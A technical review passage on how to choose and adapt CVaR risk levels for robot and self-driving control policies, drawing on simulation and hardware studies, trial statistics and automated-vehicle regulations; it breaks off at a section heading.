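Zeng and Dixit compared risk levels in simulation and on hardware. They trained walking policies on flat ground at levels of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and a risk-neutral baseline, using ten seeds for each. They then ran each policy in 1,000 parallel simulations under eight disturbances not used in training.

| Disturbance | Best setting |
|---|---|
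| Velocity readings that drift | 0.05 |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | 0.05 |
| Rough ground with height differences up to 10 cm | lower levels better |
| Sudden pushes every five seconds | lower levels better |
| Random floor friction | 0.25 |
| Outdated sensor readings 60% of the time | 0.25 |
| Random joint stiffness | risk-neutral |
| A slope of 20 degrees | risk-neutral |

When readings drifted or commands were delayed, the policy trained at 0.05 had nearly twice the baseline's mean return and tail return. So a strict risk level can improve even the average return when conditions differ from training. Zeng and Dixit regard the last two disturbances as the closest to the training conditions, which would explain why extra caution did not help there.

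The limit varied in this sweep because the floor on tail return changed with each policy's own results. The results compare complete training recipes that use different risk levels, and a designer with a fixed cost limit may find that a different level works best.

A real Unitree Go2 robot ran two of the levels and the baseline on flat ground, on a ramp, and on turf that hid soft cones 11 cm high, with 15 reported trials for each setting. On the turf, a trial succeeded if the robot followed commands and stayed on its feet for 80 seconds. The 95% confidence intervals in the table, calculated for this report, show the range of true success rates compatible with the results of 15 trials.

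| Ground | Policy | Success | 95% interval | Time (s) | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.05 | 100% | 80–100% | 18.0 | 1.05 |
| Flat | 0.25 | 100% | 80–100% | 15.0 | 1.31 |
| Flat | Risk-neutral | 100% | 80–100% | 12.0 | 1.35 |
| Ramp | 0.05 | 55% | 31–76% | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| Ramp | 0.25 | 70% | 45–87% | 12.5 | 1.32 |
| Ramp | Risk-neutral | 30% | 13–55% | 7.4 | 1.18 |
| Turf | 0.05 | 85% | 60–95% | 77.0 | 1.01 |
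| Turf | 0.25 | 60% | 36–80% | 59.2 | 1.14 |
| Turf | Risk-neutral | 55% | 31–76% | 64.2 | 1.09 |

A lower time is better on every surface except turf, where the time is how long the robot kept going and a higher one is better.

The risk-neutral robot walked fast and lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected. At a risk level of 0.25, the robot settled into a steady trot, and most of its failures on the ramp came from drifting off the side. At 0.05, it took short steps and could not climb at all in 30% of ramp trials. When Zeng and Dixit commanded full speed (1 m/s) at this level, the robot stayed still at the ramp or when a foot was caught in a cone. Failing to move on command is one sign that the risk level is too low.

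A single success rate does not distinguish falls from refusals to climb. If 30 of the 45 percentage points of failure at 0.05 on the ramp were refusals, other failures made up only 15 points, compared with 30 at 0.25 and 70 for the baseline. An operator who can carry the robot up the ramp may prefer 0.05, the strictest level, but one who needs it to reach the top would prefer 0.25. Testers should therefore count falls and refusals separately, in keeping with the distinction between cost and reward.

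The risk-neutral policy did best on the simulated slope but had the lowest success rate on the real ramp. One possible reason is that the simulations measured return, which rewards speed as well as stability. Another is that they reset the robot every 100 steps, or two seconds at the real robot's control rate, which could easily be too short for a slowly developing fall to show up.

### What fifteen trials can establish

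The intervals in the table come from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for robot policies with ten trials each. With an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

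With 15 trials, a confidence interval for a success rate can span more than 40 percentage points. The success rates in the table also can't be exact for 15 trials, because 8 successes would be 53% and 9 would be 60%, and no rate between those is possible. Either Zeng and Dixit rounded the rates or they ran a different number of trials. Multiples of 5% would fit 20 trials.

The difference on the ramp between 70% at a risk level of 0.25 and 30% for the baseline is probably real. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 3% of experiments with 20 trials per policy. With 15 trials per policy, the probability would be 3% if the counts were 11 and 4, but 14% if they were 10 and 5. The evidence that 0.05 is better than the baseline on turf is weaker, since a gap like that would occur by chance in about 10% of experiments. These trials don't show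 whether 0.05 or 0.25 is better on either surface.

A walking time carries more information than a success or failure. On flat ground, the robot took six seconds longer at a risk level of 0.05 than with the risk-neutral policy, about three times the standard error of the difference. The slowdown is therefore better established than most of the safety benefit.

Smaller differences in success rate take many more trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The same calculation gives about 163 trials per policy for 55% against 70%, and 24 for 30% against 70%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials only show that the true success rate is above about 83%.

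Success rates measured over a small number of trials are imprecise. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the margin of error near a 50% success rate at about 30 percentage points for 10 trials and 10 points for 100. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17. Their success rates differ by almost 19 points, but there is an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

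These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Runs on the same afternoon, with the same battery and floor, are likely to give similar results, which makes the true error larger than calculated. The calculations also apply only to the policies tested. If only one trained policy per risk level is tested on the robot, more trials can show which policy is better but not whether the risk level caused the difference.

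### Inserting a peg

In manipulation tasks, the risk level may apply to uncertainty about an object. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that must put a peg into one of two boxes. The near box fits only small pegs, while the far box fits every size. The peg's size is unknown, and the arm has time to try only one box. The distance each command will move the arm is also unknown, but the arm can learn it within a step.

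The method gives the policy a range of plausible values, which narrows as the arm moves, and trains it for average performance over the worst share $\alpha$ of that range. The table compares it with three other methods at four risk levels. Each figure is the lowest return among 50 sampled combinations of peg and step size, averaged over 20 ranges and ten seeds.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
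|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 |
| Bell-curve critic, given the range | 56.6 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 68.3 |
| Training on the worst cases, given the range | 22.1 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 67.4 |
| Training on the worst cases, without the range | 0.0 | 11.4 | 43.2 | 41.3 |

Xie and colleagues name 0.5 as the best risk level for their method, but its lead over 0.25 is only 2.3, with a standard error of about 5.6. Its lead over 1 is 9.9, with a standard error of about 6.5. The sweep moderately supports some risk aversion but doesn't support choosing 0.5 over 0.25.

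The differences between methods are much larger. At 0.25, the method in the last row never learns to insert the peg, because it discards most of the successful insertions when training both the policy and the critic. Xie and colleagues train first for the average and then for the tail, and their critic learns from all the data throughout. A designer who tested only the method in the last row would conclude that a level of 0.25 doesn't work for this task.

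The best level also changed with the task. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method of Xie and colleagues had its highest worst-case return at a level of 1 (187.8, compared with 169.1 at 0.25). For a simulated running robot, the results at 0.5 and 1 were almost equal. In both tasks, 0.75 was the worst of the four levels. There is no obvious reason for 0.75 to do worse than both 0.5 and 1, so much of this variation probably comes from training.

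Groom and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and reliability when a robot picked up a cube. They could not train a CVaR policy for this task and used another risk measure, which gradually gives more weight to worse outcomes instead of counting only those in the tail. In 800 simulated attempts at a difficult reach, the risk-averse settings improved the average of the worst fifth of returns. Risk-seeking settings gave a higher mean return because the robot grasped the cube sooner and held it at its target for longer, but some of the hurried grasps were poor. Groom and colleagues chose the worst fifth as a compromise between reliable statistics and attention to bad outcomes. That fifth contains 160 runs, which is enough for a fairly steady average.

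Their results also show that a policy trained to work at many risk levels did not behave, at its neutral setting, like a policy trained only to be risk-neutral, because its training had included situations that arise under other settings. A comparison should therefore include a separate risk-neutral policy as a baseline.

### Picking a level from the results

The designer first rejects every policy whose measured CVaR for complete runs, plus a margin for sampling error, is above the required limit. A policy must meet this limit in the ordinary test and under each disturbance that the requirement covers.

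In the hazard task, suppose the requirement is a CVaR of at most 15 at a level of 0.1. Only the policy trained at 0.1 has a measured value below the limit, at 14.3, but its standard error of at least 2.5 is too large to be confident that it passes. The designer could train again with a limit of 10, or at a level of 0.05, and use more test runs. If the requirement applied at a level of 0.5, all three CVaR policies would pass comfortably, and the one trained at 0.9 would be the best choice because it has the highest return of the three.

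The designer compares completion and time among the policies that pass. If two levels differ by less than the error, it is sensible to choose the one with the lower tail cost. If lowering the level reduces completion but no longer reduces the tail cost, there is no reason to lower it further.

Some results change abruptly between two risk levels because the robot switches to another route. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), a simulated robot crossing terrain with craters increasingly takes a longer, safer route as the level falls. When neighbouring levels lead to different routes, the designer should train at a few levels in between to find where the switch occurs. The designer should then choose a level well away from that point, because it moves with the estimated probability of an accident.

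When the best risk level differs between conditions, as it did for the walking robot, the choice depends on where the robot will work. If ramps and turf are weighted equally, the average success rates in Zeng and Dixit's trials are 70% at 0.05, 65% at 0.25 and about 43% for the baseline. The difference between the first two is too small to show which is more reliable, but 0.25 is faster on flat ground and on the ramp. A level of 0.25 would be reasonable for a robot whose falls do little damage. If a fall could injure someone, 0.05 would be preferable because it had a lower rate of failures other than refusals. A robot that moves between very different surfaces may need to change its level.

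Hardware trials are best kept for the last two or three candidates. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands and their evaluation, recommends about 100 real trials to measure one success rate to within ten percentage points. It also describes a way to combine real trials with matching simulated ones, which saves up to a quarter of the real trials if their results agree closely and none if they are unrelated. A tester can stop early if one candidate is clearly better, provided the stopping rule was set before testing began. According to *Physical AI*, one such test for robot policies reduced the number of trials by up to 32% without making more errors.

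## Setting the level for road vehicles

A road vehicle can injure pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, none of whom chose its risk level, whereas a legged robot that falls on a ramp mostly damages itself. Other road users brake when the vehicle pulls out too early, which prevents many collisions, and they close up behind it or overtake when it hesitates. A warehouse robot can usually stop when it is unsure, but a car that stops in the wrong place can block a junction or cause a rear-end collision.

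### Counting the harm from hesitation

If the cost leaves out the dangers of hesitation, a low risk level looks safer than it is. Suppose two controllers each make 10,000 left turns across oncoming traffic. The bold one has 20 collisions with oncoming cars, each with a cost of 100. The hesitant one has five, but its sudden stops also cause 200 minor rear-end collisions with a cost of 10 each. The hesitant controller's total cost is therefore 2,500, compared with 2,000 for the bold one, but it would appear to be just 500 if the rear-end collisions were left out.

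| Collisions counted | $\alpha$ | CVaR, bold | CVaR, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming only | 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Oncoming only | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| Oncoming only | 0.01 | 20 | 5 |
| Both kinds | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Both kinds | 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| Both kinds | 0.01 | 20 | 14.5 |

The hesitant controller looks four times as safe as the bold one at every level if we count only oncoming collisions. If we count both kinds, it is slightly worse at levels of 1 and 0.05 but better at 0.01, where severe collisions make up more of the tail. Even at 0.01, the bold controller's CVaR is only 1.4 times as high.

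The cost should therefore include collisions behind the vehicle, even when the other driver is legally at fault, and the time the vehicle spends blocking traffic. The simulator should also include drivers who sometimes react late, because if every simulated driver brakes perfectly, sudden stops cause delays but no collisions.

### Turning and merging

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) was an early demonstration of an adjustable risk level for driving. It used simulations of a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a highway. The policy controlled the car's acceleration, and a separate controller steered. Each of the other drivers randomly yielded, ignored the car or sped up. A collision earned −50, a completed manoeuvre earned between 10 and 60 depending on how quickly the car finished, and a run with neither outcome earned 0. A single network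 took the risk level as an input and learned to maximise the CVaR of the return at whatever level it was given.

At levels of 0.3 and below, the policy completed every left turn without a collision, even when the other cars were faster or more numerous than in training. At a level of 1, it collided in 15% to 26% of runs. The results for the merge were different. The table gives the range over six settings with faster or denser traffic, each run 100 times. DDPG is the standard risk-neutral method that Tang and colleagues extended.

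| Policy | Collisions, training traffic | Completed, training traffic | Collisions, harder traffic | Completed, harder traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 0% | 100% | 1–5% | 95–99% |

In the harder merges, the policies with low risk levels did not keep the high success rate that Tang and colleagues describe for their risk-averse policies. At a level of 0.02, the car avoided nearly all collisions because it almost never merged. This problem did not appear under the training conditions, where the car completed every run at every level from 0.02 to 0.6.

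The reward helps to explain why the policies at low levels waited, since it did not penalize standing still. Suppose a completed merge earns 25, a collision earns −50, and the chance of a collision is $p$, which is below the level $\alpha$. Merging then has a CVaR of $\big(25(\alpha - p) - 50p\big)/\alpha$, while never merging earns 0. Merging is better only if $p$ is below $\alpha/3$, which is 33% at a level of 1, 3.3% at 0.1 and 0.7% at 0.02. If waiting also carried a 1% chance of a rear-end collision that earned −50, the threshold at 0.02 would double to 1.3%.

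Tang and colleagues first tried raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000, and found that the car often didn't attempt the manoeuvre. By the same reasoning, a risk-neutral car with a penalty of 1,000 merges only when the chance of a collision is below 2.4%. A risk level of about 0.07 with the original penalty gives the same threshold. Either change can stop a car from merging if waiting isn't penalised.

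The levels reported by Tang and colleagues may be wrong. They assume a normally distributed return, but their printed formula evaluates the normal density and distribution function at $\alpha$ instead of at the point where the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns begins. If their software did the same, the nominal level of 0.02 was really about 0.51, and the nominal level of 1 was about 0.84. Something besides the level also seems to have affected the results. At level 1, the policy collided in 15% of left turns in the training traffic, while DDPG, which is also risk-neutral, had no collisions. Training one network for all levels may have made it perform worse at the highest levels. The experiment is good evidence that more weight on the tail makes a car wait longer, but a designer shouldn't copy its numbers.

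They also ran the policies, without retraining, in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. In 100 left turns, collisions fell from 42% at a risk level of 1 to 24% at 0.5 and none at 0.2. In 100 merges, 2% of runs at 0.2 had collisions but 15% were unfinished, compared with 4% and 7% at 0.5. Zero collisions in 100 turns is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

### A junction without traffic lights

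In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a driving policy at a simulated junction without traffic lights, where the car has to find its own gap in traffic. In one test the car had random destinations in ordinary traffic, and in the other it turned left in traffic that was 50% denser. Five critics each predict the distribution of future return, and the policy maximises the average of their CVaRs.

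Li and colleagues varied the level from 0.1 to 1. Lower levels generally led to fewer violations, meaning runs that ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. But at the lowest levels, the car treated normal situations as very dangerous and froze. The risk-neutral setting had more violations, and they chose 0.25 as the best compromise.

This choice depends on details of the method. The critics predict 32 quantiles, so a level of 0.25 means averaging eight of them, while a level of 0.1 means averaging only about three, which makes the estimate noisier. The level also affects the safety filter that checks each action, because the filter's strictness depends on the uncertainty in the critics' estimates of the same tail. Li and colleagues report that very low levels made the uncertainty estimates fluctuate more, so the filter may cause some of the freezing at those levels.

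The reward penalises delay through a term that grows with the square of the distance to the destination, but it does not penalise holding up other people. The other cars predict movements two seconds ahead and yield to avoid collisions. Both features probably make hesitation less harmful in the simulator than on a real road.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested the filter, which limits how fast the car may close in on another vehicle or the edge of the road. They compared two fixed versions, versions that adapt to the critics' uncertainty, and no filter, all at a risk level of 0.25. A run counts as frozen if it times out because the car made too little progress.

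| Filter | Success, ordinary | Frozen, ordinary | Violations, ordinary | Success, dense | Frozen, dense | Violations, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed, version 1 | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Fixed, version 2 | 8.9% | 82.4% | 8.7% | 9.1% | 83.5% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive, version 1 | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
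| Adaptive, version 2 | 91.7% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 87.1% | 4.1% | 8.8% |

With a fixed filter, the car froze in more than four runs out of five. At the same risk level without a filter, it froze in about 1% of runs or fewer, so the filter caused the caution, not $\alpha$. Part of the effect arose during training, because a car that the filter keeps nearly stationary meets few difficult situations from which to learn a better policy. An engineer who saw only the frozen car might raise $\alpha$, which would not correct the problem with the filter.

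The fixed filters also improved safety very little in ordinary traffic. Version 1 had 4.6% violations when fixed and 4.5% when adaptive, even though the fixed filter kept the car almost stationary. In dense traffic, the fixed filter reduced violations from 7.9% to 3.4% but eliminated nearly all successful runs.

The adaptive filter relaxes the limit whenever uncertainty is below the 95th percentile of its usual range. A car just inside the safe region can then leave it at the next step, so the filter no longer strictly guarantees safety. Its low violation rates come only from simulation.

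The risk level made some difference without any filter. In ordinary traffic, a risk-neutral policy, trained with a similar group of critics to maximize the average return, had violations in 15.2% of runs, against 10.1% for the risk-averse policy. The risk-neutral policy also froze more often, in 5.9% of runs against 0.1%, so moderate risk aversion did not make the car more hesitant. These gaps are uncertain because each method had three training runs, and results varied widely between those of the risk-neutral method.

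### Different caution at the same level

*DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) provides a second example of caution that doesn't come from the risk level. In the CARLA simulator, a planner had to steer a car past a stationary obstacle whose position it estimated with a camera and a laser scanner. Four methods constrained CVaR at a level of 0.1, which the paper labels 0.9, but differed in how they allowed for errors in the estimated position. A fifth trusted a single estimate and used no risk measure. Ham and Ahn ran each method 100 times with a parked car, which the perception software had been trained to detect. They then replaced the parked car with a motorcycle and mounted the scanner at a different height, so that the software was often wrong.

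| Allowance for perception error | Success, car | Collisions, car | Success, motorcycle | Collisions, motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, single estimate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CVaR over the predicted positions | 93% | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| CVaR with a fixed extra allowance | 29% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| CVaR with an allowance based on estimated variances | 78% | 0% | – | – |
| CVaR with an allowance based on the software's confidence | 100% | 0% | 95% | 2% |

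With the car as the obstacle, success ranged from 29% to 100% at the same risk level. The method with the fixed allowance stayed furthest from the obstacle and often found no permitted path. The method based on estimated variances failed because its formula works only when the software is very confident, and it could not be applied to the motorcycle.

In the motorcycle experiment, a strict risk level also gave limited protection when perception was wrong. Plain CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ still led to a collision in 28% of runs, because the true position was often far outside the predicted distribution. Ham and Ahn reduced this to 2% without changing $\alpha$, by widening the set of possible distributions when the software was unsure. The obstacle never moved, so the experiment didn't test how such a car would behave among drivers who react to it.

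When a car is too cautious, it makes sense to test it in simulation with the filter and the extra allowances switched off before changing the risk level. If the car stops freezing, the designer should adjust those parts first.

### Ranking possible paths

Many recent driving systems use a neural network to propose a list of paths from camera images and then choose the one with the best predicted score. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, add the tail to this last step. They keep an existing planner, DrivoR, which proposes 64 paths, and replace the part that scores them. For each path, the new scorer predicts how well the drive would turn out in four possible futures and then estimates ten quantiles of the outcome. The lowest two give the CVaR at a level of 0.2. With $\mu$ for the mean outcome and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation between the four futures, the final score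 is

$$0.5\,\mu + 0.5\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2} - 0.1\,\sigma .$$

Suppose one path has a mean of 90 and a tail of 50, and another has a mean of 84 and a tail of 76. Before the small deduction for spread, they score 70 and 80, so the car takes the second path even though the first has the higher mean.

The new scorer improved on DrivoR in three tests. NAVSIM-v1 replays recorded traffic for a few seconds while the car follows its chosen path. The hard part of NAVSIM-v2 adds views from positions that the recorded car never reached. In HUGSIM, the car drives through reconstructed scenes, and its earlier decisions affect the situations it meets later.

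| Test | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM-v1, overall score | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM-v1, progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM-v2 hard, overall score | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| NAVSIM-v2 hard, progress in the second stage | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| HUGSIM, overall score | 35.7 | 39.5 |
| HUGSIM, route completed | 49.8 | 50.1 |

In the two NAVSIM tests, the car gave up a little progress for safety. On the easy HUGSIM routes, it completed 76.5% of the route, compared with 80.9% for DrivoR, but its overall score was slightly higher.

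Zhao and colleagues built their scorer by adding components one at a time to a simplified version of DrivoR. Together, the additions raised the NAVSIM-v1 score by 2.3 points and the NAVSIM-v2 score by 5.7. Ranking paths by tail risk, the last addition, contributed 0.3 and 0.7 of those points, respectively. Predicting how each path would play out over several seconds contributed more.

With only four futures, any level of 0.25 or below trains the scorer on the single worst one, so lowering the level from 0.2 to 0.05 would have no real effect without more futures.

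NAVSIM-v1 also penalizes hesitation lightly. The recorded cars don't react to the tested car, and the main collision measure counts only collisions that are the tested car's fault. A car that brakes for no reason loses some progress in this test, but on a real road the driver behind might hit it.

Li and colleagues settled on a level of 0.25 for a return that mixes progress and collisions, Ham and Ahn on 0.1 for the distance from an obstacle, and Zhao and colleagues on 0.2 for a driving score. The similarity between these levels means little because they apply to different quantities. None of them corresponds to a stated rate of injury.

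### Official safety criteria

The law sets criteria for how safe a vehicle must be in use and leaves the settings inside its planner to the manufacturer.

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, comes closest to setting a numerical risk level. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. It gives an indicative level of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

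The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft sets no single performance figure. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

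The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the first, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the second, which does not provide for mutual recognition. The rules require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles' performance continuously and store safety data. Officials expect them to take effect in January 2027.

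In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. They must also aim to make the roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. This second aim resembles the "positive risk balance" that a German government ethics commission called for in 2017, which justifies automated driving only if it causes less harm than human driving.

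These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose human drivers as a whole, including drunk, tired and distracted ones, cause two deaths in ten million hours, and careful, competent drivers cause one. An automated vehicle that causes 1.5 has a positive risk balance but is less safe than a careful, competent driver. Because the balance is a total, it can also be positive when one group, such as cyclists, is worse off.

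A rate as low as the EU's figure is hard to confirm by driving, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. The Korea Herald cites an estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025. If they each drove 12 hours a day, they would need about ten months to reach that total, with every car running the same, unchanged software. This is one reason for regulators to ask for a safety case, which can combine road data with simulation and analysis of the design.

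### Why a fleet-wide rate does not fix the level

A planner's constraint usually applies to a single manoeuvre and to something other than deaths, such as the distance to another car. The planner's level therefore can't be derived directly from a rate such as $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, although the conversion procedure for a whole run starts from such a rate.

Suppose a car makes ten left turns an hour across oncoming traffic, and that all its fatal accidents happen there. Its planner requires the CVaR of the violation margin to be at most zero. With bell-shaped prediction errors, a car that always goes as close as this allows comes too close in about $0.4\alpha$ of turns. Let $c$ be the share of these close approaches that end in a collision, and suppose that one collision in 1,000 is fatal. The expected number of deaths per hour is then

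$$10 \times 0.4\alpha \times c \times 0.001 = 0.004\,\alpha c .$$

Setting this equal to $10^{-7}$ gives $\alpha c = 2.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The planner can use a level of 0.1 if one close approach in 4,000 ends in a collision, but it needs 0.01 if one in 400 does. A car that makes only one such turn an hour could use a level ten times as high in either case. The level that meets the same legal rate therefore varies widely with the route and the other drivers.

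The share $c$ is low mainly because other people brake or swerve. A designer who sets the risk level using a value of $c$ measured in today's traffic is relying on them to prevent most collisions. Their reactions may also change. If drivers learn that robotaxis always give way, they may leave smaller gaps, and if many cars pull out boldly, drivers may have less room to brake.

A fleet-wide rate also doesn't determine how to divide the risk between manoeuvres. A company could meet it with cautious turns and fast motorway driving, or the reverse, and each choice would expose different people to danger. A designer can give each type of manoeuvre a share of the rate and tune the planner's risk level until the complete vehicle passes a test in simulation. The test should also limit how often the car freezes or blocks traffic, since otherwise the car could pass most easily by waiting.

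### Driving styles in deployed vehicles

Companies already adjust how cautiously their vehicles drive, and some let the driver choose. They don't publish enough about their planners for us to know whether any of them uses CVaR. A driving style may only change the target speed or the distance to the car in front.

Tesla's driver-assistance software offers several driving profiles. In early 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because the software could let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h) if it detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal, and Tesla removed the function after meeting with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others, and NHTSA asked the company for information about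 it. The driver must supervise this software and remains responsible for the car. The new UN rules don't cover assisted driving of this kind.

The company that runs a driverless taxi service decides how assertively its cars drive. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, said in 2025 that it had made its cars more assertive because an overly passive car can disrupt busy traffic. This is a reasonable aim, since hesitation can be dangerous. But an assertive car also relies more on other road users to avoid collisions, so a company should measure how often they have to brake hard for its cars, as well as how often its cars collide.

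The risk level applies to a return that combines progress with harm, so a style setting can change the accepted risk of a collision even if the level stays the same. In the merging example, a completed merge earned 25, and the car merged when the chance of a collision was below $\alpha/3$. If a "hurry" setting doubles the value of a completed merge to 50, the threshold rises to $\alpha/2$, which has the same effect as raising the level by half.

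If the safety limit were a separate constraint, the driving-style setting would change only how the car chooses among paths that meet it. The passenger could ask for faster acceleration or fewer lane changes, but the limit on danger to other people would stay the same. A faster style may still come closer to that limit than a gentler one, so the manufacturer should test each style separately, including the gentlest, which is the most likely to hold up traffic.

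## Changing the risk level during operation

A controller with a fixed risk level leaves more room when its predictions become less certain. If prediction errors are normally distributed, a robot at $\alpha = 0.1$ keeps 18 cm of spare distance when their standard deviation is 10 cm, and 35 cm when it is 20 cm. A designer therefore needs a reason other than greater uncertainty to change the level. One reason is that a strict level may leave the robot no permitted action in a crowd. Another is that the robot may work among children in the morning and in an empty warehouse at night, or enter a place where its error estimates are less trustworthy.

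In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) looked for direct evidence that the best risk level changes. They simulated a grid where wind can turn a robot towards a pool of lava. They computed the value of each action for a light south wind, then used those values under other winds, with 100 runs at each risk level in steps of 0.1.

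| Wind | Best level | Failures at best level | Average over levels | Failures at worst level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong south | 0.5 | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 0.1 | 22% | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 0.9 | 34% | 44% | 49% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that users can't easily pick one good risk level in advance, but their experiment doesn't show that the best level changed. The best and worst of the ten levels differed by 3, 11 and 15 percentage points. If all ten were equally good and the runs independent, chance alone would produce gaps of about 7, 14 and 15 points. Zeng and Dixit's walking robot is better evidence that the best level changes, because it did best at different levels on different surfaces.

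### A level set by the operator

The simplest arrangement is to let a person choose the risk level. NAVER LABS's *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) describes a policy for a wheeled robot that takes the risk level as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. In 500 simulated runs, the policy collided less at a risk level of 0.25 than at higher levels and earned a lower return, as intended. A policy trained only at 0.25 earned a much lower return than the adjustable one. That policy also wavered from side to side in front of obstacles on a real 107-metre course through a cluttered office. A risk-neutral policy collided five times on the same course, while the others collided at most once.

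This arrangement fails if the operator misjudges the surroundings or forgets to change the setting. Turning the risk level down near children also makes the robot more careful, but it may still be far too dangerous for them. Every policy in the simulation averaged more than 0.15 collisions per run, which NAVER LABS attributes partly to cheap sensors with gaps in their coverage.

### Signals that lower the level

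Some controllers lower the risk level as the nearest obstacle gets closer. Others lower it when the worst predicted outcomes become more spread out. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* compares both rules on a simulated boat that has to avoid obstacles and hidden whirlpools. With a standard distributional critic, the boat reached its goal in 74.0% of the hardest runs under the distance rule, 65.3% under the spread rule and 73.3% with no risk aversion.

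The results at fixed risk levels help explain why neither rule achieved much. The success rate was 43.3% at 0.5 and 17.3% at 0.25, so lowering the level near an obstacle moved the boat towards settings that worked badly. Such a rule can only help if the policy is safer at lower levels, and a designer should check this before building one.

Schubert and colleagues use unfamiliarity as the warning. One neural network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict the list. Its prediction error $u$ is small in situations that were common in training and larger in new ones. After dividing $u$ by its running average, they set

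$$\alpha = e^{-u}.$$

A situation with an average error gets a level of 0.37, and one with three times the average error gets 0.05.

On a simulated two-legged robot crossing obstacles, this method cut the rate of falls to a quarter of the risk-neutral policy's rate and a seventh of the rate for fixed risk-averse policies. So the fixed risk-averse policies fell more often than the risk-neutral one, which suggests that their training went badly. These falls happened during training, so the result is stronger evidence for safer learning than for a good response to new dangers after deployment.

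Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A dangerous stair edge that appeared in thousands of training runs is familiar, so the level there is close to 1, while a harmless new carpet makes the robot cautious. If the running average keeps updating in operation, a robot in a permanently strange place will drift back to a level of about 0.37. When the level was instead set by $\alpha = 1 - u$, a simulated four-legged robot with varying weight and friction barely improved after its first 200,000 training steps, possibly because that formula gives an average situation a level of 0 when $u$ is the scaled error.

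*TravSUITE* (2026) adjusts the tolerated risk based on the vehicle's speed. The tolerated risk falls slightly at each step when the speed is above one threshold and rises slightly at each step when it is below another, so the vehicle takes more risk when it makes little progress. But the vehicle may be slow because the ground ahead is dangerous. Without a ceiling, the tolerated risk would keep rising while the vehicle waited in front of a ditch.

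### Raising the level to find a way through

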